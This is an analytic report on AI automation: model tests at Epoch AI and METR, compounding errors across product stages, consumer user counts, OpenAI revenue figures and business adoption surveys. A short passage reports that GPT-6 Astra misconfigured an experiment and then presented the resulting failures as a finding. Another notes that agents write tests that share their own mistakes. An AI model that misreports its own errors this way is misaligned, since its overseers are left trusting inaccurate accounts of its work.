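Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results against a list of what it expects from an employee.

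The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that a failed task because a manager would have rejected or revised every submission. They also warn that the score doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

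When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Ordinary software tests would have missed both mistakes because the programs ran and produced output.

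Epoch AI tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One organization's work is a small sample, and a research institute's tasks differ from a software company's. But the interactive data tools are small software products, and the test covers steps that coding benchmarks skip, such as gathering background and working out what a colleague would find acceptable. Epoch AI removed basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and Epoch AI's staff now use AI for part of that work.

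METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included several tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

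Designing an evaluation is closer to making a customer database than rating philosophical arguments is, because the designer has to understand what a group of specialists needs and only those specialists can decide whether the result is good. Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But Faisal notes that METR has only a few judgment tasks, too few to show how quickly models are improving. Nobody can yet calculate crossing dates for this kind of work as they can for coding.

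METR's earlier tests suggest the same. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatic checks.

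Other benchmarks from 2026 also show low completion rates, though they tested models of different ages. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

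A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites older figures for freelance work from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real projects. The best agent fully automated 2.5 percent of them, and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current agents may do much better. The reasons for failure are more likely to still apply. Of the failed projects, 45.6 percent were below professional standard, and another 35.7 percent were incomplete or in unusable files.

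Running a business is the most open-ended test so far. Wiblin describes simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin concluded that, as of July 2026, AI still struggled to run a business.

### How errors add up over ten stages

A high success rate at each stage can still mean a low success rate for the whole product. The plant-watering app has no old data to migrate, which leaves ten stages. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each stage, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing the whole app without retries, it would need a success rate of about 99 percent at each stage.

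Checking and retrying raise the chance of success. If a check catches every failure and the agent gets one more attempt, also with a 90 percent chance of success, each stage succeeds 99 percent of the time. The following table shows the resulting chance of completing all ten stages, and how it changes when the checks are less reliable.

| Checks, with one retry after each failure they catch | Chance that all ten stages succeed |
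|---|---|
| No checks | 35% |
| Checks catch half of all failures | 57% |
| Checks catch every failure in six stages and none in the other four | 62% |
| Checks catch every failure | 90% |

The third row resembles the app, where users' needs, design, compliance and support are hard for a program to check. Even unlimited retries at the other six stages would raise the total only to 66 percent, the chance that all four unchecked stages succeed (0.9⁴). A person who reviewed just those four stages could therefore improve the odds more than any number of additional software tests could.

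A benchmark of sales work shows the same effect. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that the company Rox tested 49 models on 36 tasks. Most of the leading models had average scores of 85 to 91 percent but fully completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. If the average score is the share of requirements a model met, a completion rate of about 30 percent is roughly what tasks with seven to 13 independent requirements each would produce. Completion was close to zero for revenue operations, the sort of work a customer database supports. Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap between partial and complete success is too wide to dismiss.

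Real stages are not independent, and this can make the true figure higher or lower:

- **Some projects are easier than others.** If an agent handles every stage of nine projects in ten and fails at every stage of the tenth, it succeeds at 90 percent of stages and also completes 90 percent of the products.
- **Retries may repeat the same failure.** If all of the 10 percent are cases in which the agent fails every time, a common pattern in METR's data, retrying achieves nothing and the total stays at 35 percent.
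- **The check may contain the same mistake as the work.** An agent that has misunderstood what a customer wants will write tests for the wrong thing, and its program will pass them. In a case that Malo and colleagues cite, a physicist noticed that an agent's calculation was physically invalid although it had passed all the numerical tests.
- **Some stages allow no second attempt.** An agent can run a test again, but it can't take back 10,000 emails to the wrong customers.

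The last two problems affect the customer database more than the app. The database's requirements are easier to misunderstand, and more of the mistakes with it happen in live systems.

### Whether a project is more than its tasks

Calculating stage by stage assumes that a product is the sum of its stages. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, written in late 2025, disputes this. Its author helped create Writely, which became Google Docs, and later founded Scalyr, which made software for finding faults in large web applications.

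Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or roughly one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they arose and did not worry about the long-term effects of their decisions. Scalyr took about 100 person-years over a decade. Its engineers ran thousands of servers and could never have kept up by fixing faults one at a time. They had to look through a month of problems, see a pattern and find one change that would remove a whole category. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new strategy and years rebuilding the product around it.

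The argument is that these are different skills, and that practice on small projects doesn't teach them. People on a long project also learn something from each piece of work, such as a fact about the data or a better way to test, and after 20 such discoveries they may rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, that understanding doesn't accumulate.

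Second Thoughts therefore sets the threshold for full automation of software engineering at projects of 100 person-years. At the seven-month doubling time then in use, an AI would first succeed at half of such projects around the start of 2035. Using the horizon and doubling time from November 2026 would move that date to mid-2030 but would not change the argument about skills.

One reply is that developers can train agents on whole projects instead of isolated tasks, which would give the agents practice in planning, dividing up work and recovering from mistakes. Redwood Research's experiments give this some support, because an agent that notices and corrects its own errors can keep going almost indefinitely, and each doubling of project length may then be easier than the one before. But training on a project requires a way to score it. Tests can score a program when it is finished, but they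 can't measure whether engineers will be able to change it three years later. Redwood Research also thinks that training runs generally can't use as many resources as the largest real projects, though skills from smaller projects might carry over.

So far, the evidence supports parts of both positions. Agents have done months of work on a single program, which was not to be expected by early 2026 under Second Thoughts' forecast. Their typical faults were poor priorities, messy code and losing sight of the purpose, as Second Thoughts predicted. The argument is weak for small products. Writely took one person-year and, by this account, needed hardly any of the skills that Scalyr did.

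### Consumer apps and business systems

For a simple consumer app, the stages that AI handles worst also need the least work. The person who wants the app often knows what it should do, can judge the design by using it, and can answer the few emails that come in. Failures usually do little harm. One person working with agents can therefore already produce such an app, with AI writing most of the code, tests and fixes. Removing the person is harder, because the agents would have to decide what is worth building. Large consumer apps, such as those that hold money or private messages, are more like business systems.

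The customer database requires judgment at nearly every stage, from people in different departments. No public test has yet required agents to find out what such a company needs, migrate its real data, set its permissions, satisfy an auditor and keep the system running for a year. Until one does, longer time horizons are evidence about only part of this work. AI could write almost all the code for business software well before it can replace the people who specify, approve and support it. It will probably replace them first for small internal tools, which users can check themselves. Regulated systems and those a company can't operate without are likely to come last.

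## Consumer use and what people pay

Whether AI reaches full scale in consumer apps depends on how many people use it, what they let it do, and who pays for it. Forecasters have the best data on the number of users, which they usually project with an S-shaped curve. A new product tends to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain.

### Adoption curves

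The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, which METR also uses for success rates. For adoption, the curve rises over time:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

*N* is the number of users, and dN/dt is how fast it grows. *M* is the ceiling, the largest number of users the product will ever have, and *r* is the early growth rate. While *N* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The product gains users fastest when it reaches half its ceiling, and after that growth slows toward zero.

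The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting a product:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

*F* is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, 1 − *F* is the share who have not, and dF/dt is the rate at which *F* grows. The coefficient *p* measures how readily people adopt independently of other users, such as after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient *q* measures imitation, and it is multiplied by *F* because people hear more about a product when more people have it. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve.

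In a 1990 review of studies of earlier products, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. At those values, a product gains 6 percent of its eventual users per year when 10 percent of them have adopted it, 11 percent when half have, and less than 4 percent when 90 percent have.

Both models require a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. Curves with very different ceilings look nearly the same until growth slows, and by then a forecast is less useful.

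### The number of users so far

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. It had 500 million by March 2025 and 800 million by October 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported 910 million, short of the billion OpenAI had wanted by the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* announced that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* reported that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in the year to October 2026.

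These counts are not comparable. Suppose 100 people use an app every day and another 100 use it once a month. The app has 200 monthly users but only about 125 weekly users. Gemini's billion would likewise be smaller as a weekly count. OpenAI's 1.2 billion covers all its products, while the earlier figures cover only ChatGPT. Adding the OpenAI and Gemini totals would double-count people who use both.

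ChatGPT's history shows how hard it is to estimate where user numbers will level off. All three logistic curves in the table pass through 100 million users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

| Assumed ceiling | March 2025 | September 2026 | September 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 530 million | 1.2 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 3 billion | 490 million | 1.6 billion | 2.9 billion |
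| 6 billion | 470 million | 1.9 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Reported | 500 million | 1.2 billion | |

In March 2025, all three curves were within about 30 million of the reported number, so nobody could have used it to choose between them. By September 2026, the curve with the lowest ceiling fitted best. ChatGPT can't have had more users than all of OpenAI's products together, so its growth had slowed at least as much as the table suggests.

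That doesn't make 1.5 billion a good estimate of the ceiling, because a temporary slowdown looks the same as an approaching limit. The Decoder reports that growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, allegedly because of that model, and recovered with its successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then told staff that ChatGPT was growing by 10 percent a month. At that rate, 910 million users would have become almost 1.8 billion in seven months. The actual increase was to 1.2 billion, or about 4 percent a month, so Altman's figure would have been an even worse basis for a forecast than the low ceiling.

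Lower prices, better models and free versions with advertising can also raise the ceiling, and competitors can lower it. A person who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini no longer counts toward OpenAI's total but still uses AI, so OpenAI could stop growing well before consumer AI does.

### Extrapolating to 2029

OpenAI's reported total grew by about 50 percent in the year to September 2026. At that rate, it would reach 1.8 billion by September 2027, 2.7 billion a year later and about 4 billion by September 2029.

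The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025. Four billion weekly users would be two-thirds of them. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which has more than 1.1 billion internet users, so the company would need about four-fifths of everyone online elsewhere to use its products every week. Instagram has 3 billion monthly users, according to The Daily Upside.

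OpenAI expects slower growth. Its target is 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, according to The Decoder. Reaching that from 1.2 billion would take growth of 22 to 29 percent a year, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end or the start of that year. At that pace, OpenAI would have between 2.2 and 2.6 billion weekly users in September 2029. That range is more believable than 4 billion, though OpenAI missed its last big user target, and the low curve in the table reaches only 1.5 billion.

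Even 1.5 billion weekly users would satisfy many definitions of full scale, so the forecast for chat is fairly safe unless full scale means that nearly everyone online uses it.

### Chat and agents that act

Someone who asks for one recipe and someone whose agent plans the meals, orders the food and pays for it each add one to a count of weekly users. The second use requires much more trust because a person can ignore a bad recipe, but an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the person's money.

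*AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025, companies would advertise agents as personal assistants for tasks such as ordering a burrito, and that these agents would struggle to find many users. The AI Futures Project judged both parts correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and few people took up agents of this kind. Over the same period, use of the coding agent Claude Code grew more than tenfold in three months. Programmers can test an agent's code before they rely on it, which is harder to do with a hotel reservation.

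The technology has improved since then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, quotes an early tester who disliked parts of GPT-6.2 but praised its ability to operate a computer as "nuts". One tester's enthusiasm doesn't show how many people use the feature. A useful measure would be the number of people who let an agent complete a purchase, booking or similar action in a given week, but the totals that OpenAI and Google announced don't separate them from people who only chat.

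The Bass model can at least show the assumptions behind a forecast for agents. With July 2025 as the starting point and the average values from the 1990 review, agents would reach about 9 percent of their eventual users by July 2027 and 23 percent by July 2029. The three curves for ChatGPT have growth rates between about 1.15 and 1.45 a year. If *q* were 1.2 for agents, with *p* still at 0.03, they would reach 21 percent by July 2027 and 77 percent by July 2029. So anyone who expects personal agents to be in common use by 2029 is assuming that they will spread about as fast as chat did, and the weak start in 2025 is some evidence against that. These percentages are shares of eventual users, and nobody knows how many people will ever want an agent to shop for them.

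### How much each user brings in

Revenue roughly indicates how much people value a service, though free services can be valuable too. Forlini, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $42 per user per year, or $3.50 a month. If all of it came from $20 monthly subscriptions, there would be about 210 million subscribers, or one in six weekly users. Much of the revenue comes from businesses, so the average consumer brings in less than $42 a year.

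OpenAI plans to earn more from non-paying users through advertising. It expected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The projections assume 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, or $36 of advertising revenue per user that year, compared with about $2 in 2026, so most of the growth would have to come from earning more per user. The case for this is that people often tell a chatbot exactly what they want to buy, while Google and Meta partly have to infer it.

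OpenAI had little evidence for these numbers when it gave them to investors. Its advertising trial had reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under two months. The Information called the 2026 target ambitious, since the company had started testing advertisements only that February, and called the later targets even more ambitious. Advertising could also make people trust an assistant less, which would matter more for an agent that chooses products than for one that only answers questions.

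### Four revenue figures for one company

In the second half of 2026, news reports gave very different figures for OpenAI's revenue. The following four are consistent with one another.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $35 billion | Revenue OpenAI expects for the whole of 2026 |
| $40 billion | Revenue from July to September, multiplied by four |
| $50 billion | Annualized revenue at the end of September and again at the end of November |
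| $70 billion | Annualized revenue in September, with partner sales counted in full |

Booked revenue is what a company records for a period that has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports booked revenue for July to September, which was almost three times that of a year earlier. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a full year. It is higher than booked revenue when a company is growing, because the latest month is higher than the average of the months before it. By the end of September, OpenAI was earning about $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion over the quarter.

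Annualized revenue has no standard definition. Forlini notes that companies may base it on a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes annualized revenue as money from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage. The usage part is less certain, since customers who pay by use can cut back at any time.

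The difference between $50 billion and $70 billion comes from sales through cloud companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share on some of these sales. If the cut were $30, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $70, although both would keep $70. Both methods follow US accounting rules, and the choice depends on factors such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

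Forecasters have to state which method they use. If the full count stays at 1.4 times OpenAI's own figure, OpenAI's annualized revenue will reach $100 billion under the full count when the company's own figure is $71 billion. At 50 percent growth a year, OpenAI's own figure would reach $100 billion ten months later.

### Revenue forecasts for 2027 to 2029

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its revenue forecasts. In 2024 it expected to reach $100 billion a year in 2029. When an interviewer suggested in late 2025 that it might reach that level in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about ’27?" (Fortune, 2025). The growth rates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) imply revenue of about $60 billion in 2027 and $96 billion in 2028. By early 2026 OpenAI's forecast for 2027 was $62 billion, according to The Decoder, and its forecast for 2030 was more than $280 billion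 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). By December 2026 its forecast for 2027 had risen to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

In a presentation from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's expected revenue was $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030 and about $840 billion for the five years together, according to 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, citing the *Financial Times*. That leaves about $454 billion for 2027 to 2029. If revenue grows at a constant rate from 2027 to 2030, it would be about $90 billion in 2027, $140 billion in 2028 and $220 billion in 2029.

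OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat its forecast by $100 million, and the company now expects $35 billion for 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast early in the year. The fourth quarter should bring in nearly $13 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. But annualized revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and was about 20 percent below what the company had expected internally.

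The table shows what different growth rates would mean for 2027 if annualized revenue is still $50 billion at the start of the year and then grows steadily.

| Growth during 2027 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | Revenue for the whole of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 1.5x | $75 billion | $62 billion |
| 2.5x, about the same as in 2026 | $125 billion | $82 billion |
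| 2.8x | $140 billion | $87 billion |
| 3.8x | $190 billion | $105 billion |

Growth of 50 percent would meet the forecast from early 2026. Meeting the December forecast would take growth of about 12 percent every month, which is faster than in 2026 and from a base more than twice as large. If OpenAI's revenue had been on plan in November, at about $62 billion, growth of 2.6x would have been enough. The $105 billion figure now looks too high, and between $60 billion and $85 billion looks more likely, unless the stall proves brief.

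Epoch AI found no company that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue in three years, and OpenAI would have to do it in about two. Google was doubling its revenue each year when it reached $10 billion, while OpenAI was tripling its revenue. The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence against such growth than it was in 2025, because Anthropic has since grown even faster.

*AI 2027* projects revenue of $140 billion in 2027 for its fictional leading company. Its figures for earlier years are annualized, and if this one is too, it belongs in the middle column of the table. OpenAI's planned $105 billion for the year would require annualized revenue of about $190 billion by the end of the year, so its plan is now more aggressive than the scenario. The scenario's earlier figures were close to OpenAI's actual revenue. It predicted $18 billion for 2025, when OpenAI reached about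 $20 billion, and $55 billion for 2026, which OpenAI had nearly reached by November under its own accounting and had passed under the full count.

Revenue is still an imperfect measure of consumer adoption. OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses doubled between July and September, according to Forlini, so total revenue can rise quickly with little change in consumer use. OpenAI also cut its prices sharply in 2026 to compete for business customers, and if prices halve, use can double without raising revenue.

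## Business software: predictions and measured adoption

The market analysts Gartner and IDC have forecast how far AI will spread through business software by 2029. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) published three predictions about agentic AI, its term for agents. Two months later, Gartner (2025) added another for the end of 2026. Gibson (2026) reported IDC's main prediction in November 2026 in *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029*, where "AI-first" means that companies leave operations and decisions to agents. The starting point of 13 percent comes from Gibson (2026), in *The five layers AI-first is rewriting*.

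| Firm | Prediction | Due | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | End of 2027 | None given |
| Gartner | "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously" by agents | 2028 | 0% in 2024 |
| Gartner | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI" | 2028 | Less than 1% in 2024 |
| Gartner | "Forty percent of enterprise applications will be integrated with task-specific AI agents" | End of 2026 | Less than 5% in August 2025 |
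| IDC | 60% of the 2,000 largest companies will "run most of their business processes AI-first" | 2029 | 13% in 2026 |

IDC has described its method in general terms. According to Gibson, a team of analysts in each of 25 research areas uses the company's own data to choose ten developments, and gives each a date and a likely effect on business. IDC's *Worldwide Digital Business and AI Transformation 2025 Predictions* explains that the analysts also rate each prediction on its complexity, its impact on organizations and the time until mainstream adoption. None of these ratings is a probability, so a reader can't tell whether 60 percent is a middle estimate or an ambitious one. IDC points out that its 25 teams independently reached the same conclusion, but they could easily make the same mistake because they work for the same company and use its surveys.

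Gartner's June release cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Nineteen percent said their organization had made significant investments in agents, and another 42 percent said it had made conservative ones. People who attend such webinars are probably keener on new technology than most managers. The poll covered investment, so it can't have produced a figure for cancellations or for the share of decisions that agents make.

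### Whether the predictions can be resolved

Gartner's two predictions about applications are hard to reconcile, since one has agents in 40 percent of business applications by the end of 2026 and the other has them in only 33 percent by 2028. Gartner may have revised its forecast within two months, or used a stricter definition in June. The release with the newer figure also gives it as "up to 40%", which any share from zero to 40 percent would satisfy.

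Checking either prediction requires a list of applications and a test for what counts as an agent. Counting every product on sale equally gives a small supplier's scheduling tool the same weight as Microsoft Word, while weighting products by users could produce a very different share. The test for an agent matters even more. Gartner complains that suppliers relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, which it calls "agent washing", and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were real. The share of business applications with agents may well have passed 40 percent by December 2026 if suppliers' labels are enough, but it could be far lower by Gartner's stricter standard.

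The prediction about cancellations doesn't specify which projects count. Suppose companies had 1,000 agent projects in June 2025 and cancel 500 of them by the end of 2027, while starting 3,000 more and canceling 300 of those. They have then canceled half of the original projects, but only 20 percent of all 4,000. A survey could resolve this by tracking the projects that a fixed group of companies had under way in June 2025. Companies in this example also end up with more than three times as many projects as they started with, so a high cancellation rate wouldn't show that agents had failed.

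Nobody can count "day-to-day work decisions". A bank's fraud filter approves or blocks millions of payments a day without human help, yet Gartner's starting point for 2024 is zero, so the prediction must exclude such systems. It doesn't define which systems count. If a support agent reads a complaint, looks up an order and issues a refund, that could be one decision or five. A narrower prediction, such as the share of support requests that agents close without a person, would be easy to check from company records.

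IDC's prediction specifies a population and a year, but not what counts as a process. A company with 200 processes might hand 110 small ones, such as sorting invoices and resetting passwords, to agents and keep people in charge of the 90 that account for most of its costs. That company would be AI-first by number of processes, but not by costs or working hours. IDC's own figures differ widely depending on the definition. In October 2025, IDC (2025) placed only 1 percent of organizations at its most advanced stage of AI use, while its 2026 starting point for AI-first companies is 13 percent.

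IDC (2025) expects more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million agents in 2025 and growth of 2.5x a year. But a company that runs 10,000 copies of one agent could report one agent or 10,000. *Gartner: here's how AI will remake business in the next three years* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Gartner prediction that more than ten billion agents will be burdening public services alone by 2030. The tenfold difference is probably due more to how each firm defines an agent than to any disagreement about the future.

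IDC predicted that the 2,000 largest companies would spend over 40 percent of their core IT budgets on AI-related initiatives by 2025, and FutureCIO lists this among the firm's top ten predictions. The research firm Forrester expects AI to reach about 20 percent of all business technology spending in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend*). This suggests that IDC's figure was much too high, but doesn't prove it, because large companies spend more on AI than others and "AI-related" can cover a wide range of spending.

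### Measured adoption

The US Census Bureau has the best data on how many businesses use AI. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and roughly 20,000 answer. In mid-November 2025, 17.3 percent said yes. By November 1, 2026, the share was 25.0 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

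*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes in how the Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and just under 10 percent of businesses said yes that September. It then asked about AI "in any of its business functions", which covers a manufacturer that uses AI only to write advertisements. The reported rate among manufacturers rose by 159 percent with this change. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", after an executive order told federal agencies to use that name for AI. The first result under the new name was 24.2 percent, down from 24.6, and the next was higher than both, so the new name seems to have had little effect.

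Businesses have predicted their own use of AI quite well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that businesses in a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. The actual share was between 20.6 and 21.8 percent from mid-May to late July. If adoption keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it did from November 2025 to early October 2026, before the latest change in the survey's wording, half of US businesses will use AI by the autumn of 2029. If growth from that period instead continues on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, half will use it around the end of 2028.

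Other surveys give much higher or lower numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census data with a survey of workers and a survey of executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The main sources on agents are Gartner's survey of 360 managers of business applications (2025), Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, IDC's survey of July 2026, and McKinsey's annual survey, presented in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks McKinsey's results down by department.

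| What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees that used AI in the past two weeks | 41% | Willison |
| All US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Kent Applied |
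| Enterprises with agents in live work processes | 95% | Gibson |
| Organizations testing, introducing or already using agents | 75% | Gartner |
| Large organizations that are scaling up agents | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Organizations that have deployed agents | 17% | Gartner |
| Organizations scaling up agents in a given department, for several departments | 5–8% | IDM |
| Enterprises that run most processes AI-first | 13% | Gibson |

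Much of the spread in the first five rows comes from the choice between counting firms and counting people. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with 100 employees between them don't, 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 90 percent of the workers are employed at one that does. The US economy is similar, since 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees and large firms use AI most. Allen therefore recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that use AI, the survey of workers for the share of people who use generative AI in their jobs, and the 78 percent figure only as an upper bound on access to it.

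The gap between 17 and 95 percent for agents is harder to explain. Gartner usually surveys technology executives in the middle of the preceding year, so its 17 percent may describe 2025. Adoption grew quickly after that, and IDC reported a rise from 29 to 50 percent of enterprises in four months. But 50 percent is still far below the 95.4 percent from IDC's July survey. IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) presents the July result as the end of the debate over whether companies have moved beyond trials. A figure that high more likely means the survey covered companies already spending on AI, or counted nearly any automated assistant as an agent. Even these respondents had agents in only 11 live processes on average, a small part of what a large company does.

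McKinsey's department figures come closest to measuring whether companies run a process on agents. The share scaling agents was 8 percent in marketing and sales, 7 percent in human resources, and 5 percent each in legal, corporate finance and supply-chain management. Because an organization may be scaling agents in only one department, 40 percent of large organizations can be scaling them while most of their departments are not. Census data show the same pattern for AI in general, with 57 percent of the businesses that use it doing so in three or fewer functions. Both findings make IDC's 13 percent for AI-first companies look high already.

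The speed IDC forecasts is less of a problem. A rise from 13 to 60 percent in three years corresponds to a logistic growth rate of about 0.77 a year. Among US businesses with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to around 40 percent in October, which is about 0.7 a year on the same measure. For IDC to be right, running most of a company on agents would have to spread slightly faster than using any AI at all, which is a much easier step.

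Returns lag behind use. IT Pro reports that about 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, but only 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of their company's operating profit to it, according to Forkast. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

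### Building software instead of buying it

A company that has coding agents can also stop buying some of its software. Malo and colleagues set out the choice as a comparison of two sums over a fixed period:

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = writing + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures

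The company should build if the second sum is lower, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as trust and control.

A hypothetical company with 500 employees pays $45 a month per person for a customer database. The figures below are invented but plausible for a three-year period.

| | Buy | Build with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $810,000 | |
| Integration and administration | $90,000 | |
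| Writing the code | | $50,000 |
| Checking and security review | | $100,000 |
| Moving the data | | $50,000 |
| Hosting | | $75,000 |
| Maintenance (one and a half engineers) | | $675,000 |
| Expected cost of failures | | $100,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $1,050,000 |

Buying is cheaper, and would be even if agents wrote the code for free. But if agents halved the maintenance cost, building would cost about $710,000 and the company should switch. Building may also be cheaper for a small tool. Twenty people who each pay $15 a month for a screen recorder spend $10,800 over three years, and a replacement that takes a day to build and an hour a month to maintain might cost half that.

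Surveys suggest that companies have started to make this choice. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had skipped a software purchase. Among companies that earn the most from AI, the share was nearly half, according to Forkast. EY (2026) found in July that many senior leaders at US companies were having custom software built in-house, but that a majority were also reconsidering their approach because of what the AI costs to run.

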